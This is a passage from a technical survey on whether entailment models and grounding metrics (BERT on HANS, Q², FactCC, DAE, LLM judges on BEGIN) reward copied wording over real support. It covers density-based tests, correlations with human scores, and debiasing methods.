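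Other experiments also suggest that the bias toward overlap comes from fine-tuning, the final stage of training on labelled pairs. Rajaee and colleagues gave BERT a fill-in-the-blank version of the task before any such training. It got 58% of the entailed HANS pairs right and 53% of the others, which shows little preference for either answer. After training on 32 examples, it got 98% of the entailed pairs right and 3% of the others. A random sample that small would usually contain no full-overlap pairs, so BERT was probably extrapolating from the fact that entailed hypotheses tend to share more words with their premises. Balancing the examples by overlap helped only a little, and the results varied widely between runs.

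Zhang and Pavlick deliberately trained Llama-2-7B to treat overlap as support. They used generated data in which every entailment pair had full overlap and no other pair did, and the model's accuracy on pairs with misleading overlap fell towards zero. Training on generated data that wasn't selected this way did not consistently make the habit worse.

### The opposite error

A model that has learned to associate shared words with entailment may also have learned to associate new words with a lack of entailment. Rajaee and colleagues tested for this in BERT and its successor RoBERTa after training both on MNLI. They sorted the caption pairs in Bowman's collection by overlap (K-Precision) and measured the percentage each model got right.

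| Overlap | BERT, entailed | BERT, not entailed | RoBERTa, entailed | RoBERTa, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 to under 1 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 0.6 to under 0.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.4 to under 0.6 | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 0.2 to under 0.4 | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0, under 0.2 | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| None | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

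BERT accepted 86.7% of non-entailed hypotheses when overlap with the premise was full, but only 55.5% of entailed hypotheses when overlap was below 0.2. Used as a grounding metric, it would be more likely to pass a false statement made entirely of the source's words than an accurate one in new words. In the drug example, Answer A falls in the top row. Answer B, with a K-Precision of 0.375, falls in a row where BERT rejected more than a third of the entailed hypotheses.

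This penalises accurate paraphrase. Suppose two systems give only supported answers, but one copies every word from the source and the other mostly uses its own words. At the rates in the table, BERT would label 99.7% of the first system's answers as supported, but only 55.5% of the second's. The difference would come entirely from style, and the second system might well be more useful, for instance if it puts medical language into plain words.

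A shortcut may not explain the whole drop, because low-overlap pairs may also be harder. One of them requires a model to match "youthful human beings" around "a flat surface" with young people at a table, and "a card game" with poker. Rajaee and colleagues also warn that the less common kinds of pair in this collection may include labelling mistakes.

A stronger test is to change the wording of a pair while keeping its label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns that might go with a particular label, such as more than half of the words being shared, and then to edit examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer. Removing any of three overlap patterns lowered the probability that both BERT and RoBERTa assigned to entailment by more than three percentage points on average. When patterns occurred together, the edits removed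 them together, so the effect of overlap alone may be smaller. A human reviewer also found that only 45 of 50 edits had kept the right label. Still, the results are direct evidence that rewording a supported statement can lower its score.

The bias towards accepting copied text nearly disappears once a hypothesis contains a few new words. BERT correctly rejected 83.0% of the non-entailed pairs with overlap between 0.8 and 1, probably because many of them change one obvious word, such as "men" to "women". The bias against new wording, however, grows steadily as overlap falls, so incorrect rejections may be the more common problem for a system that paraphrases heavily.

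### Debiasing

Much of the research that followed HANS tried to train the shortcut out of models. One common method, product of experts, combines the main model's predictions during training with those of a weak model that can learn little beyond shortcuts. The main model then gains little from examples the weak model already gets right, so it learns more from the rest.

When Rajaee and colleagues applied this method to BERT, its accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS rose from 29% to 62%. But its accuracy on the entailed half fell from 98% to 72%, so part of the gain came from the model labelling more pairs of both kinds as non-entailed. Neither this method nor the two others they tried improved accuracy much on entailed pairs with low overlap. A developer who chose a debiased model for its HANS score would still have a metric that penalised paraphrase.

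Ravuru and Srivastava got better results with a weak model whose only input was whether their surface patterns were present. The table shows the percentage of misleading HANS pairs that each model classified correctly before and after debiasing, averaged over three training runs.

| Misleading pairs | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5 | 54.3 | 80.5 | 88.4 |
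| Subsequence | 1.4 | 15.3 | 30.2 | 36.4 |
| Constituent | 5.3 | 29.0 | 40.7 | 52.0 |

After debiasing, accuracy on entailed pairs stayed above 97%, so the improvement did not come simply from rejecting more pairs. But BERT's gain on overlap pairs is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs, and it still accepted about 85% of the misleading subsequences. These pairs are the most like extractive answers, because the hypothesis is an unbroken copy of part of the premise.

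### Larger models

Larger models and longer training once looked like a simpler fix. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) tested models on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The smaller version of BERT classified 3.6% of the misleading pairs correctly after one pass through the MNLI training data and 43.5% after six. The larger version of RoBERTa reached 92.4% after six passes. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs differed much less, from 83.8% for the weakest of these models to 89.3% for the strongest, so it barely reflected the improvement on HANS.

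Models could still rely on the shortcut even though Bandel and colleagues considered this part of HANS practically solved. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, the smaller RoBERTa did well on overlap pairs but much worse on subsequences and constituents. When Rajaee and colleagues used all of HANS, longer training helped little, and BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose only from 29% to 33% after 20 passes. Paraphrase detection was also harder. On PAWS, the collection of word-swapped sentences, the best model Bandel and colleagues tested recognised only 42% of the non-paraphrase pairs.

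More parameters don't help much when there are few training examples. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) trained language models with up to 32 billion parameters on 32 of Bowman's caption pairs. The best model, which had 13 billion parameters, got 83% right on other caption pairs but only 57% on HANS.

LLMs prompted without task-specific training do better. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. In the same study, BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 52% on HANS and called 95% of the pairs entailed. GPT-4o's HANS score is still well below the linguists' 97%, and an overall score doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. A model could score 82% by accepting every entailed pair and 36% of the others, which would favour copied text. It could also score 82% by rejecting every non-entailed pair and 36% of the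 entailed ones, which would be too strict with copied text.

A higher HANS score can be misleading. In another experiment, Min and colleagues added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, which raised GPT-4o's HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%. Sentences with the same meaning often had different graphs, so the graphs exaggerated superficial differences and GPT-4o rejected more pairs. This helped on HANS, where sentences that look alike often differ in meaning, but hurt on ordinary pairs. Low overlap may also cause problems, though the evidence is weaker. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLMs tended to do worse at inference from metaphors when the premise and hypothesis shared less wording, but these pairs also tended to be longer.

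GPT-4o is an old model by late-2026 standards, and HANS scores for the strongest current models are hard to find. The most recent evidence on shortcuts in LLMs comes from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, November 2026), which removed all the nouns from NLI pairs and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each of eight LLMs kept. A model that fell from 90% to 60% on a three-way task, for example, would keep (60 − 33.3)/(90 − 33.3), or 47%. The seven LLMs that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 70% on MNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasoned first, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI.

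The models might have done better on MNLI because they had seen it during training. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some pairs imitated MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known cues, such as using a negation to write a contradiction. When they removed the nouns, every model kept more of its accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs. When they left only nouns and verbs, which deletes words such as "not" and "never", the seven models they tested kept more of their accuracy on the pairs that avoided those cues. The LLMs could not have memorised these pairs, so they were evidently using cues in the hypothesis.

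The models did not depend on those cues, however. All eight scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free pairs. These pairs were easy, and most had a label from only one volunteer, but the scores are good evidence that modern LLMs can judge entailment without the familiar cues. The study mentions word overlap as one of the cues that might explain some of the results on MNLI, but it did not vary overlap. It therefore remains unclear how much shared words still influence an LLM that judges whether a citation supports a claim.

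## Splitting a metric's results by how much was copied

A developer can measure how far a metric depends on shared words without knowing anything about its training. One way is to separate copied answers from reworded ones and see whether the metric can still tell which are supported:

1. Collect answers with their sources, and have people label each answer as supported or unsupported.
2. Measure how much each answer copies, for example by its density, which gives extra weight to long copied stretches.
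3. Sort the answers into groups with low, medium and high copying.
4. Within each group, compare the metric's scores for supported and unsupported answers.

A sound metric would give clearly higher scores to supported answers in every group, and its scores for supported answers wouldn't fall as copying decreased. A copying detector would give supported and unsupported answers the same score within a group, and its scores would rise with copying. A real metric may do some of both. The table gives average scores for three imaginary metrics, with the mixed metric's scores calculated as the average of the other two.

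| Metric | High copying, supported | High copying, unsupported | Low copying, supported | Low copying, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound metric | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Copying detector | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mixed metric | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Within each group, the mixed metric looks fairly good, because supported answers score 0.4 higher than unsupported ones. But copied unsupported answers get the same score as reworded supported ones, so no single cut-off can accept all the supported answers and reject all the unsupported ones. If copying counted for more than half of the score, the copied unsupported answers would score higher than the reworded supported ones. Comparing those two cells directly is therefore also worthwhile.

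Each cell needs enough answers. Copied answers are mostly supported, so finding enough unsupported ones can take deliberate collecting. If a metric accepts half of 20 copied unsupported answers, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, compared with about 10 for 100 such answers. Density also depends on length. A six-word answer that copies everything has a density of 6, while a thirty-word answer that copies only half of its words, in one run, has a density of 7.5. It is safer to compare answers of similar length, or to repeat the split using coverage.

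### The BEGIN benchmark

Dziri and colleagues ran this test on BEGIN, their collection of chatbot responses. They trained four systems on each of three sets of human conversations. GPT-2 and T5 were plain language models, while DoHA and CTRL-DIALOG were designed for conversation based on documents. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one speaker tells another about a topic using a sentence or two from Wikipedia. The speakers in CMU-DoG discuss films using sections of Wikipedia articles, and those in TopicalChat use facts from Reddit, Wikipedia and the news. After removing toxic responses, the researchers had 12,288 to label.

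Annotators chose one of three labels for each response: fully supported by the source, containing any unsupported information, or generic. A generic response, such as "I don't know about that", is too vague to convey anything new. Three people labelled each response, and the researchers used the majority label or dropped the response if all three disagreed. Agreement was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

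About 70% of the responses were unsupported, 23.5% were supported and 6.4% were generic. In one unsupported response, DoHA copied names from the source into a false claim. The source mentioned the TV series "Pokémon" and separately said that Ringo Starr and George Carlin had narrated "Thomas the Tank Engine", but DoHA replied that Starr had created Pokémon and Carlin had directed it. CTRL-DIALOG, which uses control words to steer its output towards the source, had 30.8% of its responses unsupported, a much smaller share than the other systems.

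### The metrics and how Q² works

The researchers tested three measures of word overlap: word-level F1, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words. They also tested three measures of similarity in meaning: BERTScore, which compares word vectors; BLEURT, a model trained to imitate human ratings; and BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to the response given the source. They also trained several NLI classifiers.

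Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021) designed the remaining metric, Q², which uses questions to evaluate chatbots that answer from documents. In one of their examples, a response begins "coffee is very acidic", but the source describes coffee as slightly acidic.

1. Q² marks the names and noun phrases in the response, such as "coffee".
2. A model writes a question that has the marked phrase as its answer. Here the question is "What is very acidic?"
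3. A second model looks for an answer to that question in the source, and can report that there isn't one.
4. Q² compares the answer from the source with the phrase from the response. A perfect match scores 1 and a missing answer scores 0, as in the coffee example. If the wording differs, an NLI model judges whether the source's answer entails the response's answer. Entailment scores 1, contradiction scores 0, and for a neutral verdict Q² uses the word-level F1 of the two answers.
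5. The response's score is the average over all of its questions.

Q² drops a question if the second model can't recover the marked phrase from the response itself. It also drops questions about "I", "you", "my" or "your", because these usually concern opinions. If no questions are left, it applies the NLI model to the whole response and the source, and scores the response 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction.

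Asking questions can expose errors that counting shared words misses. In one conversation, the source text was "The giant panda is a conservation reliant vulnerable species." The chatbot replied that pandas are "reliant on vulnerable species", which reuses the source's words but changes what the animals depend on. Q² generated the question "What are they reliant on?" The answer was "vulnerable species" in the response but "conservation" in the source, so the question scored 0. The NLI step helps with paraphrase because it can match "LA" with "Los Angeles". On their own labelled responses, Honovich and colleagues found that Q² was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 73.1% without the NLI step and 65.3% for the NLI model alone.

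Small talk can lower an accurate response's score, however. A chatbot whose source described purple as a colour between blue and red said "purple is my favorite color. it's between red and blue." One of the generated questions was "What is purple?" The response's answer was "my favorite color", which didn't match the source.

### Results by density

All the word-overlap and similarity metrics, and Q², tended to give higher scores to responses that copied more, whether or not the source supported them, except for BLEURT on generic responses. Scores also differed more between labels among responses that copied a lot than among those that copied little. On every metric, unsupported responses that copied a lot scored higher on average than supported responses that copied little. A developer who used any of these metrics to choose between two such responses would probably choose the unsupported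 one.

Only Q² clearly separated supported from unsupported responses when density was low. It therefore resembles the mixed metric in the table above. It measures support but also gives credit for copying, so a cut-off that works for copied answers will reject too many reworded ones. The credit for copying may come from Q²'s components, because its questions use the response's wording and the answer may be harder to find in a source that is worded differently.

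The result is unsurprising for F1, ROUGE-L and BLEU-4, which measure copying by design. It matters more for BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore, because people use them to recognise similar meaning in different words.

The strictness of the labels may explain part of the reversal. Dziri and colleagues told annotators to count personal stories and opinions as unsupported information. If a response copied a twenty-word sentence accurately and added "I love that album", the right label was "unsupported", but a metric that averages over the response would still give it a high score. The error there is failing to penalise a small addition, rather than counting copied words as support. Strict labels can't explain why reworded supported responses score low, though, because the source backs everything in them.

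Most metrics gave generic responses even lower scores than unsupported ones, although a chatbot that admits ignorance is usually preferable to one that makes things up. Generic responses make no real claim, so it is best to leave them out when testing for copying.

The NLI classifiers seemed to err in the same direction. When density was high, they were much better at recognising supported responses and typically worse at recognising unsupported ones. But these results are F1 scores for each label, which also depend on how common the label is. Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of supported answers and 20% of unsupported ones, however much they copy. The table shows its F1 scores if 60% of the high-copying answers and 10% of the low-copying answers are supported.

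| Group | Share supported | F1 on supported answers | F1 on unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High copying | 60% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Low copying | 10% | 0.44 | 0.88 |

These scores show the same pattern as the BEGIN classifiers, even though copying doesn't affect this verifier's decisions. Supported responses were probably more common at high density in BEGIN, so the F1 results alone can't establish that the classifiers relied on overlap. The evidence from HANS and the error rates by overlap that Rajaee and colleagues reported make it likely that the classifiers did. A repeat of the test with a yes-or-no verifier should report the share of supported answers it rejects and the share of unsupported answers it accepts, since neither depends on how common each label is.

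### Training on adversarial examples

Dziri and colleagues also tried to train a better classifier. They built BEGIN-ADVERSARIAL, a training set of about 8,000 examples from Wizard of Wikipedia, with unsupported responses that would be hard to tell from supported ones. They made these in three ways:

- They altered the source and had GPT-2 respond to the altered version. The changes swapped the subject and object, replaced up to two verbs, or replaced up to two names with others of the same type. The resulting response usually didn't fit the original source.
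- They contradicted the source directly by negating a human reply or replacing its adjectives with their opposites.
- They took a human reply that relied on a different source, from a conversation that had started with the same topic.

The supported examples were human replies that had no first-person pronouns and took at least a quarter of their words from the source. GPT-2 also wrote the generic examples.

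The table shows F1 on the BEGIN test set, averaged over the three labels, for T5 and RoBERTa classifiers trained on different data. DNLI is an NLI collection for dialogue, and AugWoW contains synthetic examples for checking facts in dialogue.

| Training data | T5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| DNLI | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| AugWoW | 37.8 | 29.7 |
| BEGIN-ADVERSARIAL | 45.9 | 41.1 |
| MNLI, then BEGIN-ADVERSARIAL | 45.3 | 45.2 |

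BEGIN-ADVERSARIAL gave the best results despite being much smaller than the other sets, but its score of 45.9 is still poor. Labelling every response "unsupported" would score about 27, while individual human annotators had a precision of over 96% against the majority label.

It is also doubtful how much of the improvement came from relying less on copying. To use the MNLI classifiers on BEGIN, the researchers treated "neutral" as "generic". But a response that adds an unverifiable fact is neutral in NLI and unsupported in BEGIN, so an NLI model could classify the relationship correctly and still get the BEGIN label wrong. Training on BEGIN-ADVERSARIAL corrects this mismatch. T5's average recall over the three labels barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.4%, which suggests that training mainly changed which labels it got right.

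The choice of examples also limits what a model can learn about wording. From the altered sources, it can learn that an answer can reuse many of the source's words and still be unsupported. But the supported examples all share at least a quarter of their words with the source, so none of them is heavily reworded. A training set meant to remove the penalty for paraphrase would also need supported answers that are.

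### Longer sources

Metrics did worse on the two corpora with long sources. Sources averaged 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat. All the metrics gave higher scores to responses from Wizard of Wikipedia, whatever their label. In the other two corpora, supported responses scored almost the same as unsupported ones. F1 and ROUGE-L fall automatically as sources get longer, but the similarity metrics and Q² showed the same problem.

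This affects the density test as well. If responses from Wizard of Wikipedia also copied more than the others, some of the apparent effect of copying in the pooled results would be due to the corpus. Long sources also contain more words for an answer to match by chance, which raises coverage more than density because chance matches tend to be short. A fair split should therefore compare answers whose sources have similar lengths.

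The three corpora differ in much more than length, so BEGIN can't show that length caused the drop. In *TRUE*, the three best metrics also did moderately worse on sources longer than 200 words. Even on sources of more than 500 words, the large NLI model and a version of Q² with larger models ranked a consistent text above an inconsistent one more than 82% of the time.

More recent evidence suggests that length is only part of the explanation. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, measured how well metrics ranked supported answers above unsupported ones, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A RoBERTa model trained on MNLI scored 0.90 on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but only 0.53 on LFQA, which has long answers and sources of about 320 words. Doubling the amount of text it could process didn't help. Within LFQA, longer sources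 lowered its score by only about 0.06. On sources of similar length, it scored 0.93 on AttributedQA and 0.60 on a third collection, ExpertQA.

A better model can avoid most of the loss on LFQA. MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents, scored 0.85 there, and Claude Opus 4.8, used as an LLM judge, also avoided a large drop. For whole documents, developers often retrieve the passages most similar to each sentence of the answer and check the sentence against them. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, found that most of the six metrics they tested benefited when each retrieved passage included more of the surrounding text. The metrics were less reliable for dense claims that resembled many parts of the source.

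### Later results on BEGIN

An overall score on BEGIN doesn't show whether a metric measures support or only copying. *TRUE* included an earlier and smaller version of the benchmark, with 836 sentences from two systems trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. Word-level F1 scored 86.4 on it, ahead of both the large NLI model (82.6) and Q² (79.7). In none of the other 10 collections did such a simple measure score above 80. F1 did well on BEGIN because supported sentences shared many more words with the source than the rest did. Their average F1 overlap with the source was 0.553, compared with 0.207 for the rest, by far the largest difference in any of the collections. Counting generic and off-topic sentences as inconsistent probably helped, since they tend to share few words with the source.

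Labelling errors can also distort the density test, because they matter most in the small cells. Suppose 180 of 200 copied answers are supported and 20 are not, and annotators get 10% of each kind wrong. They will label 36 answers "unsupported", but half of those will in fact be supported. A perfect metric would score that half highly and so look partly like a copying detector. The 10% is realistic, since *TRUE* found 10 labelling errors in 100 random examples from its collections. It found 35 among 80 examples that all three of its best metrics got wrong. The copied unsupported answers and the reworded supported ones are therefore worth relabelling. This need not be a large job, as *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used two experts and three crowd workers to relabel 160 examples from each of four collections, including BEGIN.

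LLM judges have done fairly well on BEGIN, but the published results don't separate copied from reworded responses. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left out the generic responses and tested GPT-4o mini as a judge. Its F1, weighted by label frequency, was 0.84 on CMU-DoG, 0.71 on TopicalChat and 0.77 on Wizard of Wikipedia. Most of the responses were unsupported, so a metric could score well by rejecting everything. If 80% of responses are unsupported, for example, such a metric scores 0.71. Two of the other metrics in the study did reject everything on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat.

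A classifier trained on *FaithDial* (2022), a collection of corrected Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, beat the judge on two of the three corpora, with 0.74 on TopicalChat and 0.83 on Wizard of Wikipedia. But on two sets of responses from a different benchmark, it scored 0.49 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. Good results on BEGIN may therefore be weak evidence of good performance on other data.

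*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem of unequal labels by using 436 BEGIN responses, half of them supported. GPT-4, told to reason before answering, accepted about 37% of the unsupported responses and rejected about 7% of the supported ones. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on NLI data accepted about 10% and rejected about 17%. GPT-4's errors could come from accepting copied text too readily or from being lenient with all responses. Splitting the responses by density would help to distinguish these explanations.

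Limited evidence from another setting suggests that LLM judges can favour surface similarity. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared a judge with human raters on interpretations of what people had said. In some of the largest disagreements, the judge marked down inferences because the original had not stated them, though the humans considered them accurate. In others, it gave top marks to responses that closely echoed the original but that the humans found weak or unsupported. These were selected disagreements, so they don't show how often a judge makes either mistake.

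BEGIN is public, so anyone could run the density split on a current judge, but the result would be of limited use. The responses come from small models of the GPT-2 and T5 generation, and many of their errors are as crude as crediting Ringo Starr with Pokémon. A developer would learn more by labelling answers from the system they intend to use and making sure the sample includes enough unsupported answers that copy the source and supported answers that reword it.

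## Comparing a metric with a plain overlap score

Sorting answers by how much they copy works only if there are enough answers of each kind. A second test needs no sorting, and it costs almost nothing for anyone who already has human scores. It consists of scoring the same answers with a plain overlap measure, such as density, and working out three correlations:

- between the metric and the human scores
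- between overlap and the human scores
- between the metric and overlap

If a metric agrees with human judgments no better than a plain overlap score does, the overlap score could have replaced it on the answers tested. If the metric also correlates more closely with overlap than with human judgments, it may be measuring copying.

Durmus and colleagues ran this test on FactCC and DAE, the two entailment metrics that gave nearly every copied summary an almost perfect score in *Extractive is not Faithful*.

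### How FactCC and DAE work

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built FactCC by training BERT on about a million automatically generated examples to label a claim as consistent or inconsistent with a news article. A program used sentences from the articles as consistent claims, some unchanged and some translated into another language and back, which changes the wording but usually not the meaning. It made inconsistent claims by adding or removing a negation, or by swapping a pronoun, name or number. The replacement names and numbers came from the same article.

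On 503 sentences from real summarisers, FactCC was right 74% of the time, with both labels weighted equally, compared with 52% for BERT trained on MNLI. Kryściński and colleagues did not report an overlap baseline, although density carries a lot of information about their training labels. A copied 20-word sentence has a density of 20. Swapping one word in the middle for a name from elsewhere in the article leaves runs of ten, one and nine words, so density falls to (100 + 1 + 81)/20 = 9.1, while coverage stays at 1.00. The back-translated sentences make density less useful for predicting the label, because they are consistent but have low density.

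DAE stands for dependency arc entailment. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, use a parser to split an answer into its grammatical links, called arcs, such as the one between a verb and its object. For each arc, a model estimates the probability that the source supports the relationship. The answer's score is the average of these probabilities.

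The training examples came from a paraphrasing model. Goyal and Durrett labelled an arc as supported if it also occurred in the input sentence or in a correct paraphrase, and labelled new arcs in the model's lowest-ranked paraphrases as unsupported. They checked a sample by hand and found that the arcs wrongly labelled as supported were mainly exact matches in the wrong context. In one of their tests, the trained model was also biased towards accepting arcs that occurred in the input. This is a risk in the drug example because, if the parser attaches "in children" to "pain", every arc in "The drug reduced pain in children" also occurs in the source. The arcs don't include the negation, so the model would have to detect it from the surrounding words.

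Goyal and Durrett included an overlap baseline, the share of an answer's arcs that also occur in the source. They used 373 pairs of summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect, and counted how often each method gave the correct sentence the higher score. The baseline did so for 74.8% of the pairs and DAE for 83.6%. Two fairly complex methods, BERT trained on MNLI (72.3%) and a question-based metric (72.1%), did worse than the baseline.

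Durmus and colleagues tested a later version of DAE, which Goyal and Durrett described in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021). This version reads whole articles, can learn from words that people have marked as wrong, and rejects a summary if any dependency arc is unsupported.

### Scoring individual answers

The human scores came from Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*. Three experts rated summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles by each of 16 systems, using a scale from 1 to 5 for consistency with the article. An example-level evaluation treats every summary as a separate data point and measures whether the metric gives higher scores to the summaries that people rated higher. Durmus and colleagues report these rank correlations:

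| Metric | With human scores | With density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Density, a one-line formula, correlated with the human scores about as well as DAE and significantly better than FactCC, both of which are trained models.

The trained metrics did even worse in dialogue. Durmus and colleagues tested two metrics on chatbot responses based on Wizard of Wikipedia, using human labels from Dziri and colleagues. One was an entailment model that Dziri and colleagues had trained on deliberately altered text. The other, USL-H, combines three aspects of response quality. The entailment model had a correlation of 0.37 with the human labels and USL-H had 0.30, while both had correlations of about 0.51 with density. Coverage and density each agreed with the human labels significantly better than either metric did. USL-H's result is not very surprising because it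 was not built to check support, but the entailment model was built for that purpose.

Other simple attributes besides overlap are worth checking. Durmus and colleagues tried length and perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts a text) as measures of the general quality of chatbot responses. On TopicalChat, a combination of the two agreed with human ratings better than any of three trained metrics, even though neither length nor perplexity takes the preceding conversation into account.

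### Ranking systems

Someone choosing between two systems cares less about single answers than about which system is better overall. A system-level evaluation averages the scores for each system, then counts how many pairs of systems the metric ranks in the same order as people do. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores, so a metric that correlates only modestly with human judgments of single examples can still rank systems well. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

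| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs of abstractive, faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5 | 26.6 |
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |

The last column covers only systems with an average human score above 4.5 and a density below 30. Durmus and colleagues consider this group the most important because it included the best abstractive summarisers of the time.

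The results for all pairs overstate how good every measure is. Three of the 16 systems had average ratings of 4.25 or less, and the other 13 all had at least 4.65. A metric that only identified those three as worse, and guessed on the other pairs, would get 39 of the 120 pairs right plus about half of the remaining 81, or 66%. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) describe the same problem with ROUGE in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*. New summarisers typically beat earlier ones by about 0.5 ROUGE-1 points, but when two systems were that close, the ROUGE ranking had almost no correlation with the human ranking.

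Density can rank systems only if they differ in density. Suppose that density and human scores have a correlation of 0.8 across all systems. Some subgroup has a quarter of the spread in density, while everything else that affects the human scores varies as much as before. The correlation within the subgroup is then

0.8 × 0.25 / √(1 − 0.8² + 0.8² × 0.25²) = 0.32

If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.8 means that about 80% of pairs are ranked correctly, and 0.32 means about 60% are. A trained metric that relies mostly on density will lose accuracy in the same way.

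However, a narrow range should only push accuracy down towards 50%, and the measures in the table fell below that. Perhaps some older systems copied more than newer ones and still made more mistakes. For example, Pointer Generator is designed to copy words from the article, and the experts gave it 4.65, compared with 4.94 for the newer BART.

Chance could also explain it. At least five of the abstractive systems had ratings between 4.90 and 4.96, where a gap of 0.01 is about three points in total over 300 individual ratings. If the group consists of the nine abstractive systems rated above 4.5, it has only 36 pairs, and density ranked about 15 of them correctly, when guessing would average 18. The fall from 80% is probably real, but there is too little evidence to conclude that these metrics are worse than guessing.

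### Correlation and reliance

However, copied summaries in these data are more often supported, so even an excellent metric would correlate with density. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, go further and argue that a good model should use overlap. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing a shared word with one that isn't a synonym usually breaks the entailment, as in "The teacher paid the doctor". On their account, overlap is largely necessary for entailment, but models go wrong when they treat it as sufficient.

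The target for a metric's correlation with density should therefore be the human scores' correlation, about 0.38, rather than zero. A metric that reproduced the human scores exactly would have that same correlation. FactCC's correlation is 0.59, and DAE's is twice the target.

A partial correlation makes a similar check by estimating how well two scores agree once a third is held constant. With F for the metric, H for the human score and S for density,

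r(F, H given S) = (r_FH − r_FS × r_HS) / √((1 − r_FS²)(1 − r_HS²))

For DAE, the partial correlation with human scores is (0.38 − 0.76 × 0.38) / √((1 − 0.76²)(1 − 0.38²)) = 0.15, down from 0.38 before density was held constant. Holding the human scores constant instead lowers DAE's correlation with density only from 0.76 to 0.72.

These calculations make the metrics look somewhat worse than they are, because the human ratings are crowded at the top of the scale, averaging about 4.7 out of 5. If 80% of the summaries had the top rating, a metric that scored all of them above the rest, but in random order within each group, would have a rank correlation with the human ratings of only 0.69. Dividing 0.38 by 0.69 gives a rough corrected target of 0.55. DAE is still well above that, but FactCC is only just above it. The crowding doesn't explain the failure to beat density, since density was compared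 with the same ratings.

Correlations in ordinary output can't settle whether a metric relies on overlap, because its scores and overlap always vary together with other things, such as which system wrote the summary. Changing one thing at a time gives better evidence. HANS does this by keeping overlap complete in every pair, but its unusual grammar adds a separate difficulty. Joshi and colleagues found that a large RoBERTa model got 56% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, compared with 94% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs with high overlap. Researchers can also edit an answer's wording while leaving its support unchanged. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested six metrics this way in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* A third option is to retrain the metric so it can't easily use density, and see whether its rankings improve.

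### Training a metric to ignore density

Durmus and colleagues tried this with a method from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015):

1. A pretrained model called Electra reads an article and a claim and turns them into an internal representation, a list of numbers.
2. One small predictor uses that representation to decide whether the claim is faithful. It trains on FactCC's synthetic examples.
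3. A second predictor uses the same representation to estimate the claim's density, and training improves its estimates in the usual way.
4. When the density predictor's error signal passes back into Electra, the program reverses its sign. Electra's parameters therefore change in the direction that makes density harder to predict.
5. The weight on this reversed signal, λ, starts at 0 and rises gradually to 1.

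If L_faith and L_density are the two predictors' errors, θ stands for Electra's parameters and μ for the size of each training step, the update is

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_faith/∂θ − λ ∂L_density/∂θ)

The minus sign in front of λ is the reversal. Without it, Electra would learn to represent density as well as possible.

The resulting metric had a correlation of 0.28 with density, compared with 0.38 for human scores. Durmus and colleagues also trained Electra on the same data without the density predictor to see how much the predictor had contributed.

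| Metric | All pairs of systems | Pairs of abstractive, faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Electra without the density predictor | 77.9 | 27.7 |
| Electra with the density predictor reversed | 85.3 | 59.2 |

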